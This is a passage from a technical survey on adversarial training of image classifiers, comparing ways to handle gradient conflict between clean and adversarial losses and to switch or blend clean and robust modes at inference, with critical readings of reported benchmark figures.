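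Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), who are not the group behind TWINS, use a baseline that allows for this in *Decoupling Endpoint and Semantic Transition Learning for Zero-Shot Composed Image Retrieval*. Their method, DeCIR, searches for a picture given a reference image and a written change, such as adding a second bird, and does not involve adversarial attacks. One loss trains the query to match a description of the target picture, and the other trains the written change to match the difference between the source and the target. Both losses can update the same low-rank adapter in CLIP's text encoder.

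For each layer, they start from the same checkpoint and average the gradients over several batches. They then compute two cosines. $s_{\mathrm{cross}}$ compares the gradients of the two losses, and $s_{\mathrm{base}}$ compares gradients of one loss from two separate groups of batches. The interference score is

$$s_{\mathrm{base}}-s_{\mathrm{cross}}.$$

A score near zero means the two losses agree about as well as one loss agrees with itself. Over five random seeds, the score was highest in the middle and deep layers.

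This baseline would have made AutoLoRa's measurement much more informative. A clean image and its adversarial copy share most of their noise, so if the baseline compares gradients from different images, the clean and adversarial gradients should also come from different images. A high score also doesn't prove harm. If the baseline is 0.8 and the similarity between the two losses' gradients is 0.3, the score is 0.5, but a small descent step on either loss still reduces both.

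### What AR-AT's stop-gradient changed

Waseda and colleagues report numbers for a different pair of gradients. They compare the gradient of the summed clean and adversarial classification losses with the gradient of AR-AT's distance term, so the conflict they describe is between classifying images and making the representations alike.

In the simplest version of Waseda and colleagues' method, the gradient similarity hovered around zero, and the gradients had opposite signs on over 40% of the parameters. For comparison, two unrelated gradients would disagree in sign on about half. The conflict was strong when they kept only the part of the distance term that moves clean representations towards adversarial ones. Keeping only the part that moves adversarial representations towards clean ones, as AR-AT's stop-gradient does, largely removed the conflict.

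The table gives the similarities for the same networks whose accuracies appeared in the discussion of AR-AT's split normalization layers.

| Network and dataset | Neither | Stop-gradient only | Split layers only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.00 | 0.58 | −0.03 | 0.40 |
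| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | −0.01 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.22 |

The stop-gradient raised gradient similarity every time, but accuracy did not rise with it. The largest increase in similarity, from 0.06 to 0.68, came with drops of 0.46 points in clean accuracy and 1.29 points in accuracy under AutoAttack. Waseda and colleagues acknowledge that reducing this conflict does not necessarily help. Calling the conflict resolved is also a little misleading, because the stop-gradient replaces the distance term's gradient with a different one that happens to align better with the classification gradient.

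Separate normalization layers had the opposite pattern. They changed the similarity by at most 0.08 without the stop-gradient and lowered it in all four networks with the stop-gradient. Yet they raised accuracy under AutoAttack every time, so the separate layers don't seem to help AR-AT by reducing this conflict. They might still reduce conflict between the clean and adversarial losses, which these figures do not measure.

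### Changing the gradients instead of the parameters

If conflict is the problem, it should be possible to fix it while sharing every weight. PCGrad, a method from multi-task learning, leaves the two gradients alone when their cosine is positive. When it is negative, the method removes from each gradient the component that opposes the other:

$$g_1' = g_1-\frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{\|g_2\|^2}\,g_2,\qquad g_2' = g_2-\frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{\|g_1\|^2}\,g_1.$$

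Each new gradient is at right angles to the other loss's original gradient. A small descent step using their sum reduces each loss by $1-\rho^2$ times as much as a step using only that loss's original gradient. In the earlier example with a cosine of −0.5, this is 75% for both losses, whereas adding the original gradients would make the clean loss rise.

DeCIR is one of the few papers to compare this remedy with separate parameters using the same data and backbone. In the separated version, DeCIR trains a separate set of low-rank coefficients on the second loss, then merges them with the main ones after training. The scores below are percentages on three retrieval benchmarks, and higher is better.

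| Training | CIRR | CIRCO | GeneCIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main loss only | 64.46 | 24.92 | 16.50 |
| Both losses, shared adapter | 61.09 | 21.93 | 16.27 |
| Both losses, shared adapter with PCGrad | 64.20 | 24.30 | 16.43 |
| Both losses, separate coefficients, then merged | 66.08 | 27.26 | 16.86 |

Adding the second loss to a shared adapter made retrieval worse, and PCGrad reversed most of the decline. That is fairly good evidence that gradient conflict caused most of the damage. But separation also beat training on the main loss alone, which PCGrad never did. Some of that extra gain may come from merging two sets of coefficients, which can help even when both were trained on the same loss. The comparison doesn't control for this, and clean and adversarial losses may not behave like these two.

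#### Conflict-aware adversarial training

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, apply gradient projection to clean and adversarial cross-entropy. They measure conflict as

$$\mu=\|g_c\|\,\|g_a\|\,\big(1-\cos(g_c,g_a)\big),$$

where $g_c$ and $g_a$ are the clean and adversarial gradients, and they argue that it grows with the perturbation budget. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the adversarial gradient is about $g_c+H\delta$, where $H$ describes how the clean gradient changes with the input. It follows that

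$$\mu=\tfrac12\left(\|g_a-g_c\|^2-(\|g_a\|-\|g_c\|)^2\right)\le\tfrac12\|H\delta\|^2,$$

so the bound grows with the square of the budget. (For a budget on each pixel value, the paper also multiplies by the square of the number of pixel values, but the number itself is enough.) In a logistic regression on handwritten ones and twos, where the worst perturbation has an exact formula, $\mu$ did grow almost quadratically.

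This upper bound limits the conflict but doesn't show that there is any. The measure $\mu$ is positive unless the gradients are parallel, and it is large for gradients at right angles, which don't interfere with each other. It also falls whenever either gradient shrinks. The derivation gives some reason to expect little conflict at small budgets, where the two gradients should be nearly the same.

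The method, CA-AT, sets a target cosine $\gamma$, usually 0.8 or 0.9. When the cosine between the two gradients is at or below $\gamma$, it adds enough of the clean gradient to the adversarial one for the update to have a cosine of exactly $\gamma$ with the clean gradient. When the cosine is above $\gamma$, it uses the clean gradient alone. Take $\gamma=0.8$, gradient lengths of 1 and 3, and a cosine of −0.5. The update is then

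$$g_a+4.96\,g_c.$$

The clean loss falls quickly, but the adversarial loss falls at only 17% of the rate it would alone. If the cosine were below −0.6, the adversarial loss would rise. CA-AT is thus much less balanced than PCGrad. It is closer to a combined loss whose weights keep changing, mostly in favor of clean images.

CA-AT's reported robustness is still notable. Xue and colleagues trained ResNet-18 from scratch on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and their ordinary combined loss weighted its terms equally. Clean accuracy was 82.39% with the combined loss and 86.59% with CA-AT. The table below includes AutoPGD, one of the improved PGD attacks from AutoAttack.

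| Attack | Budget | Combined loss | CA-AT |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8/255 | 47.03% | 74.42% |
| PGD | 32/255 | 38.77% | 70.33% |
| AutoPGD | 8/255 | 39.96% | 63.01% |
| AutoPGD | 32/255 | 15.89% | 44.55% |

These figures are implausibly high, because quadrupling the budget should sharply reduce accuracy, yet CA-AT lost only four points under PGD. Under the full AutoAttack at 8/255, the same network had 35.17% accuracy, less than half its PGD figure. That is about seven points below ordinary adversarial training in Waseda and colleagues' experiments, though the training details differ. PGD evidently fails on many inputs where the CA-AT network is still vulnerable.

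Xue and colleagues try to rule this out with the gradient-free Square Attack. CA-AT kept 73.44% accuracy, compared with 68.08% for the combined loss. But a network trained only on clean images, which should have almost no robustness, kept 70.30% under the same attack, so the attack must have been far too weak to rule this out.

They also tested CA-AT in a setting much closer to robust fine-tuning, where they inserted small adapters into two adversarially pretrained transformers and trained them on a bird dataset and a dog dataset. CA-AT balanced clean and robust accuracy better than fixed loss weights on both datasets. The advantage was smaller for the plain vision transformer than for Swin, a variant that restricts attention to local windows. These results are reported as plots. Given the CIFAR-10 results, they need confirmation under AutoAttack before anyone relies on them.

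#### ExGrad: subtracting the clean gradient

*ExGrad* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does almost the reverse of CA-AT. At each step it computes three gradients: the clean gradient, the adversarial gradient, and an adversarial gradient taken after a small harmful change to the weights. The third comes from adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), an existing method that trains on that gradient alone. ExGrad then selects how to combine the three gradients.

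1. It moves the weights a short distance along each gradient in turn and measures how the scores on the current adversarial images respond. What counts is the margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class.
2. It restores the original weights after each trial.
3. It finds three coefficients that add up to 1 and are predicted to improve the margins most, with extra attention to images with small or negative margins. A radius $R$ limits the size of the coefficients, and they can be negative.
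4. It updates the weights once with the combined gradient.

The clean coefficient soon became negative in nearly every batch. This looks like strong evidence of conflict, but the projection of the whole update on the clean gradient suggests otherwise:

$$p=\frac{g\cdot g_{\mathrm{clean}}}{\|g_{\mathrm{clean}}\|^2}.$$

By the first-order rule, $p=0.73$ means the clean loss falls 73% as fast as it would if the step used only the clean gradient. The table gives accuracy for a WideResNet trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, along with the mean projection over the last 50 epochs.

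| Method | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | AutoAttack | Mean $p$ | Batches with negative $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWP | 82.62% | 56.48% | 51.07% | not reported | not reported |
| ExGrad, $R=0.8$ | 83.75% | 56.51% | 51.25% | 0.732 | 0.00% |
| ExGrad, $R=1.0$ | 81.19% | 58.95% | 50.71% | 0.270 | 0.92% |
| ExGrad, $R=1.2$ | 79.77% | 59.23% | 49.96% | 0.145 | 22.28% |

Even with a negative clean coefficient, the update usually lowers the clean loss. The two adversarial gradients must therefore align with the clean gradient enough to outweigh the subtraction. These figures suggest that the clean and adversarial gradients mostly agree in this network, and they are the most direct evidence available on the question. A pretrained network might behave differently early in fine-tuning, before its features have adapted to the task.

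Ye and colleagues also fixed the clean coefficient and let the method set the other two. Lowering the clean coefficient from 0.1 to 0 raised accuracy under PGD-20 from 55.53% to 56.44% and reduced clean accuracy from 84.91% to 83.27%. Lowering it further to −0.2 gave 57.40% under PGD-20 and 81.17% clean accuracy. Setting the coefficient to zero is close to what AutoLoRa does in its feature extractor, and here it increased robustness but reduced clean accuracy, much as the first-order calculation predicts.

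The gains under PGD-20 don't carry over to AutoAttack, under which the smallest radius does best. At that radius, the improvement over AWP on CIFAR-10 is only 0.18 points, within the variation over three seeds. The gains on CIFAR-100 are larger, at 3.84 points in clean accuracy and 1.75 under AutoAttack. As in the AutoLoRa experiments, all figures come from the epoch with the best PGD accuracy on the test images. A training epoch takes 1.45 times as long as with AWP. Ye and colleagues cite CA-AT but do not compare their method with it, or with any design that has separate parameters.

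### Other explanations for the gains

AutoLoRa keeps the clean classification gradient out of the feature extractor by construction, so no measurement is needed to confirm it. It is unclear whether this separation caused the gain in robustness, because the method also changes several other things.

- **Distillation.** The extractor learns to imitate the branch's predictions, and a KL term alone rescued Zhang and colleagues' network without any separate parameters.
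- **Extra capacity.** The branch's additional parameters may make it a better teacher.
- **Effective learning rate.** Removing or rescaling a gradient changes how far the weights move. Liu and colleagues gave this as one reason for the success of TWINS.
- **Schedules.** AutoLoRa's loss weights act as a warm-up for the extractor.

The effect of distillation is particularly hard to isolate. Without the KL term, AutoLoRa's extractor would be trained only on the adversarial classification loss, so apart from the shared head, the method would reduce to ordinary adversarial fine-tuning. Keeping the clean gradient out of the extractor may matter mainly because it lets the teacher and the student differ.

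A controlled comparison could separate most of these causes. Every version would start from the same robust pretrained network.

| Version | Low-rank branch | Clean loss updates the extractor | KL term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully shared | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fully shared, with PCGrad | No | Yes, after projection | Yes |
| Branch without separation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AutoLoRa | Yes | No | Yes |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | No | No | No |

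The most important comparison is between AutoLoRa and a version that keeps the branch but does not separate the objectives. The two have the same parameters and losses and differ only in where the clean gradient goes. Comparing that second version with the fully shared one would show the effect of extra capacity. If PCGrad helped the fully shared version as much as separation helped AutoLoRa, gradient conflict would be a convincing explanation for the benefit, and the branch would not be needed to fix it. As of October 2026, no published test appears to include all of these versions.

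The first four versions should use the same changing loss weights, and all five should use the same learning-rate schedule. The experiment should also control for step size, and the method Ye and colleagues used would work here. They rescaled every ExGrad update to the length of the AWP gradient, which changed accuracy under PGD-20 by at most 0.37 points, so update length explained little of their gain. The experiment should also record the lengths of the two gradients and their cosine, with a same-loss baseline, and test every version with AutoAttack. If separation helps by reducing conflict, it should help most on the datasets where $\|g_1\|^2+g_1\cdot g_2$ is small or negative in the fully shared network.

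## Switching and blending clean and robust behaviour at inference

TWINS, AR-AT and AutoLoRa each produce a classifier with a fixed balance between clean and robust accuracy. Keeping both the clean and the robust parameters lets the user choose the balance after training. The user can select one set, average the two, or give a specially trained network a number that sets the balance. Most of the experiments trained networks from scratch, so it is uncertain how well any of these methods would work in robust fine-tuning.

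### Selecting one of two stored sets

A hard switch runs the shared weights with either the clean parameters or the adversarial ones. Both modes are networks of the same size, so switching adds no computation per image. The only overhead is storing the second set of parameters, which can be as small as one classification token.

With two tokens, images in the same batch can run in different modes, because each image's token enters the network alongside its patches. A low-rank update merged into the weights is less flexible because every image in the batch passes through the same merged matrix.

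The drawback of a switch is that it has only two settings, which are far apart, so a user can't choose anything in between. When Rebuffi and colleagues gave the clean loss a weight of 0.4, switching from clean to robust mode lowered clean accuracy from 83.76% to 78.25% and raised robust accuracy from almost zero to 52.19%.

Networks with two tokens or two sets of normalization layers can run in a clean or a robust mode, but those with known results in both modes were trained from scratch. Elytra's removable low-rank patch is the closest thing to a hard switch in fine-tuning.

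### Conditioning on the loss weight

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Once-for-All Adversarial Training*, trained one network to stand in for many, each with a different weight on the adversarial loss. (Wang later led the work on NoFrost.) The loss for their method, OAT, is

$$(1-\lambda)\,L(f(x,\lambda),y)+\lambda\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L(f(x+\delta,\lambda),y).$$

Here $\lambda$ both weights the two losses and is an input to the network. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 gives standard training and setting it to 1 gives training on adversarial images alone, so its scale is the reverse of that of $\alpha$ in Rebuffi's combined loss.

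A training step goes as follows.

1. The program draws a batch of images and, for each image, a value of $\lambda$ from the set 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 1.
2. It replaces each $\lambda$ with a fixed random vector of 128 numbers. The vectors for different values are nearly at right angles to each other.
3. After every batch normalization layer, two small networks turn this vector into a scale $g_1(\lambda)$ and an offset $g_2(\lambda)$ for each channel.
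4. PGD-7 perturbs each image within a budget of 8/255.
5. The clean image and its adversarial copy both pass through the network with the same $\lambda$, and the optimizer lowers the weighted sum of their losses.

All six values are equally likely, so the average $\lambda$ is one third and the clean loss gets two thirds of the total weight.

After training, the user picks $\lambda$. The new scales and offsets depend on $\lambda$ but not on the image, so a user who keeps $\lambda$ fixed can compute them once and merge them into the normalization layer:

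$$g_1\left(\gamma\,\frac{u-\mu}{\sigma}+b\right)+g_2=(g_1\gamma)\,\frac{u-\mu}{\sigma}+(g_1b+g_2).$$

The result is an ordinary network with no extra layers. The small networks are needed only when $\lambda$ changes, and even then the user could replace them with a few stored sets of precomputed scales and offsets.

#### Why λ = 0 has its own normalization layers

The first version of OAT had a single batch normalization layer at each position, and changing $\lambda$ had little effect. On street-view house numbers (SVHN), its robust accuracy stayed between 61.81% and 62.62% as $\lambda$ went from 1.0 down to 0.1, while clean accuracy stayed below 94%. Wang and colleagues fixed this by adding a second set of normalization layers. Images with $\lambda=0$ go through the clean set, and all others go through the adversarial set.

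They chose this dividing line after training a separate ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 for each value of $\lambda$ and plotting the stored means and variances of its last normalization layer. The statistics for $\lambda=0$ were far from all the others, even those for $\lambda=0.1$, while the statistics for nonzero $\lambda$ largely overlapped. As in the similar plots discussed earlier, the networks have different weights, so the gap can't be attributed to the images.

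A better test used a network with one set of normalization layers, trained without $\lambda=0$. On CIFAR-10, this network came within half a percentage point of separately trained networks on both clean and robust accuracy for every nonzero $\lambda$. But its highest clean accuracy was 91.5%, versus 93.1% for the version with two sets.

This result fits badly with Wang and colleagues' mixed-distribution explanation for the split. At $\lambda=0.1$, a clean image and its adversarial copy go through the same "adversarial" layers, and this works well. OAT separates a network that ignores attacks from networks that give them some weight, rather than separating clean images from adversarial ones. This is closer to Zhang and colleagues' idea of two tasks.

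It is still unclear why the first version of OAT failed. It already had a different scale and offset for each $\lambda$, and in later experiments by Rebuffi's and Zhang's groups, separate scales and offsets were enough without separate statistics. Possibly, different scales in the early layers produce very different statistics in the later ones, so those layers standardize a batch with mixed values of $\lambda$ poorly. But Zhang and colleagues' networks also had shared statistics and still worked well.

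#### Comparison with separately trained networks

With both sets of layers, OAT's results on SVHN ranged from 94.43% clean accuracy and 62.16% accuracy under PGD-7 at its most robust setting to 97.07% clean accuracy and 37.32% under PGD-7 at the setting with the highest clean accuracy. In plots for SVHN, CIFAR-10 and STL-10 (a set of larger images with fewer training examples), its curve lies close to that of networks trained separately for each $\lambda$, and sometimes above it.

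OAT also worked at values of $\lambda$ it had not been trained on, such as 0.15 and 0.7. Each training value has its own random vector, and the paper doesn't say how it encodes values in between. Training on eight values instead of six hardly changed the results on SVHN. Sampling $\lambda$ continuously gave accuracies within 0.2 points of the original but needed 10% more epochs. Feeding in $\lambda$ as a plain number instead of a random vector lowered the best clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.68% to 92.53%.

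Wang and colleagues trained every network from scratch. They repeated the SVHN comparison with PGD-20, FGSM and a multi-step version of FGSM with momentum, but not with AutoAttack. The lack of an AutoAttack test matters most at $\lambda=0$, where the network is trained only on clean images but seems to keep considerable robustness. In Zhang and colleagues' networks, the clean mode had almost no robustness even under PGD-10. The shared weights may make OAT's clean setting harder to attack, or PGD-7 may miss perturbations that a stronger attack would find.

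### Later versions of OAT

The small networks that compute OAT's scales and offsets together add about 10 million parameters to a ResNet-34's original 21 million. Two later methods, FLOAT and SMART, remove these networks and keep the two sets of normalization layers. The table gives the SMART paper's comparison for ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10. Each accuracy cell shows clean accuracy, then robust accuracy at 8/255, probably under the PGD-7 attack used in training.

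| Method | Clean setting | Robust setting | Parameters, relative to ResNet-34 | Extra operations per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 94.81% / 0.84% | 87.43% / 55.72% | 1 per setting | None |
| OAT | 92.82% / 21.72% | 88.15% / 53.67% | 1.47 | 15 million multiply-adds |
| FLOAT | 95.22% / 21.97% | 89.01% / 56.31% | 1.00 | 21.28 million additions, robust setting only |
| SMART | 95.26% / 19.36% | 89.04% / 57.84% | 0.54 | 11.4 million additions, robust setting only |

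OAT's clean accuracy is two points lower than a separate network's here, a larger gap than appears in its own plots. FLOAT and SMART match or beat the separate networks in both settings.

#### FLOAT: noise in the weights

Kundu, Pedram and colleagues (2022), in *A Fast and Efficient Conditional Learning for Tunable Trade-off*, replaced the conditioning networks with random noise. For a layer with weights $W$, FLOAT uses

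$$W'=W+\lambda\,a\,\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation as the weights and $a$ is a learned number, one per layer. During training $\lambda$ is only ever 0 or 1. Half of each batch stays clean and passes through the plain weights and clean normalization layers. PGD-7 perturbs the other half, which passes through the noisy weights and adversarial normalization layers. The two losses have equal weight.

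Intermediate settings exist only at inference, where the user scales the noise by a number between 0 and 1 and sets a threshold at which the network switches from clean to adversarial normalization layers. With the threshold at 0, robustness drops sharply when the user turns the noise off, because the normalization layers switch as well. OAT has the same drop. With the threshold at 0.5, the transition is more gradual. With the noise scaled by 0.2, moving the threshold from 0 to 0.5 raised clean accuracy by 4.95 points and lowered robust accuracy by 12.37 points, averaged over five datasets.

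Under the second option, the noise grows from zero to full strength as the setting rises to 0.5, drops back to zero when the adversarial layers take over, and then grows again. The network never trained with clean layers at full noise or adversarial layers at zero noise. FLOAT is therefore better understood as two trained modes with some usable settings around them than as a continuous control.

The paper's main experiments do not include a network with two sets of normalization layers and no noise. Such a network already has a clean and a robust mode, so it is unclear how much the noise contributes to either mode. Noise can also make a network look more robust than it is, because PGD follows a gradient that changes at random from one step to the next. Kundu and colleagues therefore tested with the version of AutoAttack for randomized networks, which averages gradients over repeated passes.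 This version uses only the two improved PGD attacks, so there was no gradient-free check. In the plotted results, FLOAT was more robust than separately trained networks.

Some of the largest claimed gains warrant caution. The paper claims that FLOAT beats separate training by 34.92 points in robust accuracy at $\lambda=0$ on CIFAR-10, but its own table lists FLOAT's robust accuracy there as only 22.52%, which is less than the claimed gain.

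FLOAT's savings over OAT are smaller than they look, too:

- **Training time.** An epoch took up to 1.43 times as long with OAT as with FLOAT, but up to 1.37 times as long with ordinary adversarial training, which has no conditioning layers either. If both figures come from the same network, the extra layers slow training by only about 4%. Most of FLOAT's advantage probably comes from attacking half as many images.
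- **Memory.** At eight bits per parameter, FLOAT takes 21.28 MB and OAT 31.4 MB. A user who stores OAT's precomputed scales and offsets needs fewer than 20,000 extra numbers per setting, which removes nearly all of this difference.
- **Latency.** Kundu and colleagues estimate that a convolutional layer is up to 1.66 times as fast in FLOAT as in OAT. This comes from a formula for a simple chip, not from a measurement, and it assumes that OAT runs its conditioning networks for every image.

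OAT's accuracy can depend heavily on the set of $\lambda$ values used in training. On CIFAR-10, changing this set moved clean accuracy by up to 11.03 points and robust accuracy by up to 21.97. Some choices left the network with no robustness at $\lambda=0$, although standard training gives none there either. Wang and colleagues had earlier found almost no such dependence on SVHN, but they compared only similar sets of values.

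FLOAT, like OAT, has been tested only in training from scratch.

#### SMART: two overlapping sets of weights

*Sparse Mixture Once-for-All Adversarial Training for Efficient In-Situ Trade-off* (Kundu, Sundaresan and colleagues, 2023) also gives the clean and robust settings different convolutional weights. In its method, SMART, both settings use all the weights in the first two of ResNet-34's four groups of layers. In the last two groups, each setting uses a random half of the weights and treats the rest as zero. This choice stays fixed throughout training. SMART keeps FLOAT's noise and two sets of normalization layers.

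The overlap experiments are the most interesting part because they show what happens when the two losses share fewer weights. With no overlap in the last two groups, the robust setting had 84.60% clean accuracy and 51.56% robust accuracy. When both settings shared a quarter of the weights in those groups, the figures rose to 89.04% and 57.84%. Each setting used the same number of weights in both versions, so a difference in capacity doesn't explain the gain. Sharing weights helped the robust setting, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that gradient conflict is the main problem. The paper doesn't report AutoAttack results for these networks or variation across repeated runs, but the gain of more than four points in clean accuracy doesn't depend on the attack.

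Making the first two groups sparse as well, with no overlap anywhere, lowered the robust setting's clean accuracy to 43.20% and its robust accuracy to 9.68%. This change also halved the number of weights in the early layers, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of separation.

SMART's parameter figure of 0.54 counts the weights that one setting uses, but a user who wants to switch has to store the weights for both. In the last two groups, each setting uses half of the weights and the two share a quarter, so together they need three quarters. This brings the total to about 0.77 of a full ResNet-34.

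The reduction in computation is also theoretical, because SMART's zeros are scattered at random and ordinary hardware multiplies by zero as slowly as by any other number. The FLOAT paper tests a similar kind of sparsity and lists it as saving storage but not computation time. Kundu and colleagues report no measured latency. They trained from scratch and tested only with the main attack and FGSM.

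#### SOLAR: a head for each width

OATS, the method that SOLAR builds on, extends OAT by letting the user set both $\lambda$ and the width of the network. With three widths, it has six normalization layers at each position. At three quarters of the full width on CIFAR-10, the most robust setting of OATS beat the most robust network trained without conditioning by 0.67 points in clean accuracy and 1.34 points in accuracy under PGD-7.

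SOLAR's separate heads (September 2025) improved accuracy on SVHN and STL-10 as well as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On SVHN, they raised clean accuracy by up to 1.26 points and accuracy under PGD-7 by up to 9.01 points. On STL-10, the gains were up to 1.67 and 2.72 points. The narrowest network generally gained most. On SVHN, the smallest network takes up 387 KB and has 94.01% clean accuracy and 53.08% accuracy under PGD-7, which are 0.57 and 1.57 points higher than OATS.

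Tareen and colleagues trained both methods for 40 epochs on SVHN and 120 on CIFAR-10, while the original OAT experiments used 80 and 200. The shared schedule makes the comparison fair in that respect, but separate heads might mainly help the network learn faster, in which case longer training would narrow the gap.

The heads add little overhead. Eight of them add 0.08% to the parameters of a ResNet-34, and 64 of them add 12.32% to those of MobileNetV2, a much smaller network. These counts come from networks trained without attacks, but adversarial training wouldn't change the size of the heads. Only one head runs at a time, so the number of operations per image doesn't change. The paper reports no measured latency. Its adversarial experiments used networks trained from scratch, and PGD-7 was the only attack.

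#### Training on many budgets

*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) varies the perturbation budget during training instead of the loss weight. A single ResNet-18 trained this way had 92.08% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, 66.69% at a budget of 4/255 and 43.45% at 8/255. Doubling the sampling weight of clean images raised clean accuracy to 92.77% and accuracy at 8/255 to 44.85%. In a larger WideResNet, the same change raised clean accuracy from 94.19% to 94.56% but lowered accuracy at 8/255 from 48.27% to 46.63%. Whether more clean training reduces robustness therefore seems to depend on the network.

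### Adversarial model soups

A model soup is a network whose weights are an average of several networks' weights. Rebuffi and colleagues applied the idea to their two classification tokens. With $\phi_c$ for the clean token and $\phi_a$ for the adversarial one, an adversarial model soup uses the token

$$\beta\,\phi_c+(1-\beta)\,\phi_a$$

and leaves the rest of the network alone. Setting $\beta=1$ gives the clean mode and $\beta=0$ the robust mode. Nothing in training prepares the network for values in between, but they work. As $\beta$ rises from 0 to 1, clean accuracy on ImageNet climbs steadily from 78.25% to 83.76%, and robust accuracy falls smoothly from 52.19% to almost zero. About three fifths of the rise in clean accuracy comes between 0.3 and 0.7.

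The two tokens are nearly at right angles, with a cosine of 0.14, so their average is a good deal shorter than either one if they have similar lengths. Rebuffi and colleagues therefore also varied the weights of the two tokens independently. Accuracy changed mostly along the line of ordinary soups, and the best compromises put more weight on the adversarial token. (They used a two-step PGD attack for this test, so the exact location of the best compromise is doubtful.)

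Soups worked equally well with the other parts the researchers duplicated, such as the scales and offsets. They used AutoAttack only on the robust mode, so the evidence for robustness at the intermediate settings comes from PGD.

#### Why independent networks don't average

The same averaging fails completely for two networks trained separately. Rebuffi and colleagues trained one ViT-B/16 on clean images and another on adversarial images, then averaged all their weights.

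| Weight on the clean network | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 76.88% | 28.72% | 1.38% | 0.14% | 43.25% | 78.56% | 82.64% |
| Robust accuracy | 56.19% | 8.56% | 0.06% | 0.01% | 0.14% | 0.01% | 0.00% |

Midway between two networks, the model with averaged weights is about as accurate as random guessing among 1,000 classes. This is probably because the order of a network's hidden units is arbitrary. Two networks can compute similar features but store them in different places, so averaging their weights combines unrelated features. Two modes of one network share almost all their weights, so this problem can't arise in the shared part. Rebuffi and colleagues offer a similar intuition but note that they have no theory to support it.

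#### Ensembles and extrapolation

An ensemble runs the image through both modes and averages the predicted probabilities. Its trade-off between clean and robust accuracy was better than that of the soups, though they came fairly close. The ensemble needs twice the computation because it makes two passes per image instead of one.

The weight $\beta$ can also go slightly outside the range from 0 to 1. Clean accuracy rose from 83.76% to 83.81% at $\beta = 1.05$, and robust accuracy rose from 52.19% to 52.26% at $\beta = -0.05$. On the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, these gains are about 25 and 35 images. Going just outside the range therefore didn't reduce these accuracies, but the gains are too small to matter in practice.

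#### Distribution shift

A blend of the two modes might also do better on photographs that differ from the training images. Rebuffi and colleagues tested this without any attack on eight datasets, including ImageNet itself. Among them are ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, and the conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another and are labelled by shape.

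| $\beta$ | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | Conflict images | Mean of eight, soup | Mean of eight, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.25% | 13.39% | 56.48% | 56.30% | 56.30% |
| 0.3 | 79.74% | 16.96% | 53.36% | 57.41% | 61.08% |
| 0.5 | 81.49% | 23.56% | 49.14% | 59.08% | 61.97% |
| 0.7 | 83.05% | 33.72% | 44.38% | 60.96% | 62.18% |
| 0.9 | 83.69% | 38.23% | 40.00% | 61.23% | 61.81% |
| 1 | 83.76% | 38.37% | 39.77% | 61.18% | 61.18% |

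The best soup averaged 61.23%, compared with 57.23% for a network pretrained by filling in missing patches and then fine-tuned on ImageNet, and 58.99% for an ensemble of two independently trained networks, one clean and one adversarial. But the clean mode alone averaged 61.18%, so blending added only 0.05 points, and the researchers picked the best $\beta$ using the same datasets. Nearly all of the improvement comes from training the shared weights on both losses.

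Blending helps on individual datasets. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions of objects, accuracy was 54.43% in clean mode, 55.23% in robust mode and 55.64% halfway between them. Someone who knows what kind of images to expect could choose $\beta$ accordingly. But no single value suits both the conflict images, where robust mode is almost 17 points more accurate, and ImageNet-A, where clean mode is 25 points more accurate.

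The ensemble of the two modes has a higher mean than the best soup only because of the conflict images. On the other seven datasets, the best soup averages 64.3% and the best ensemble 64.0%, so there seems to be little reason to run the second pass on shifted photographs.

### Blending after fine-tuning

Rebuffi and colleagues trained the tokens from scratch and fine-tuned only on clean images. They did not test whether any robustness remained, or whether two tokens trained during robust fine-tuning could be blended afterwards.

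There is some reason to expect that they could. *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) starts with one robust classifier and fine-tunes copies of it, sometimes for a single epoch, to resist other kinds of attack or to do better on clean images. Because the copies have a common starting point, averaging all their weights produces working classifiers, and changing the weight $w$ in

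$$w\,\theta_\infty+(1-w)\,\theta_{\infty\to p}$$

moves the balance from one kind of robustness to another. Here $\theta_\infty$ is the original network, which resists attacks with a limit on each pixel value. The fine-tuned copy $\theta_{\infty\to p}$ resists attacks with a limit on the total size of the change. This is blending in genuine robust fine-tuning, although it averages whole networks rather than small branches.

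With low-rank branches, the natural blend of a clean update $B_cA_c$ and an adversarial update $B_aA_a$ is

$$W_0+\beta B_cA_c+(1-\beta)B_aA_a.$$

Averaging the thin matrices before multiplying them gives a different result from averaging their products, because the product then contains $B_cA_a$ and $B_aA_c$, which neither loss trained. The pool of adapters for different budgets avoids this by averaging the products. AutoLoRa has only one branch. A user could blend its two modes by adding a fraction of $BA$ to the extractor's weights, but Xu and colleagues discard the branch without trying this.

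The closest test of such scaling comes from language models. *MixAT* (2025) multiplied an adversarially trained LoRA in a seven-billion-parameter model by a constant between 0 and 1.5. Larger values made attacks succeed less often but also made the model less useful, and values between 0.5 and 1.0 gave good robustness with little loss of usefulness. Attacks on a language model change text rather than pixel values, so this is only weak evidence that the same control would work in an image classifier.

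## Choosing the mode when the input may be under attack

A network with a clean mode and a robust mode is useful only if each image is run in the right mode. The clean mode misclassifies nearly every attacked image, and running every image in robust mode loses the clean mode's higher accuracy on unattacked images.

### What a wrong choice costs

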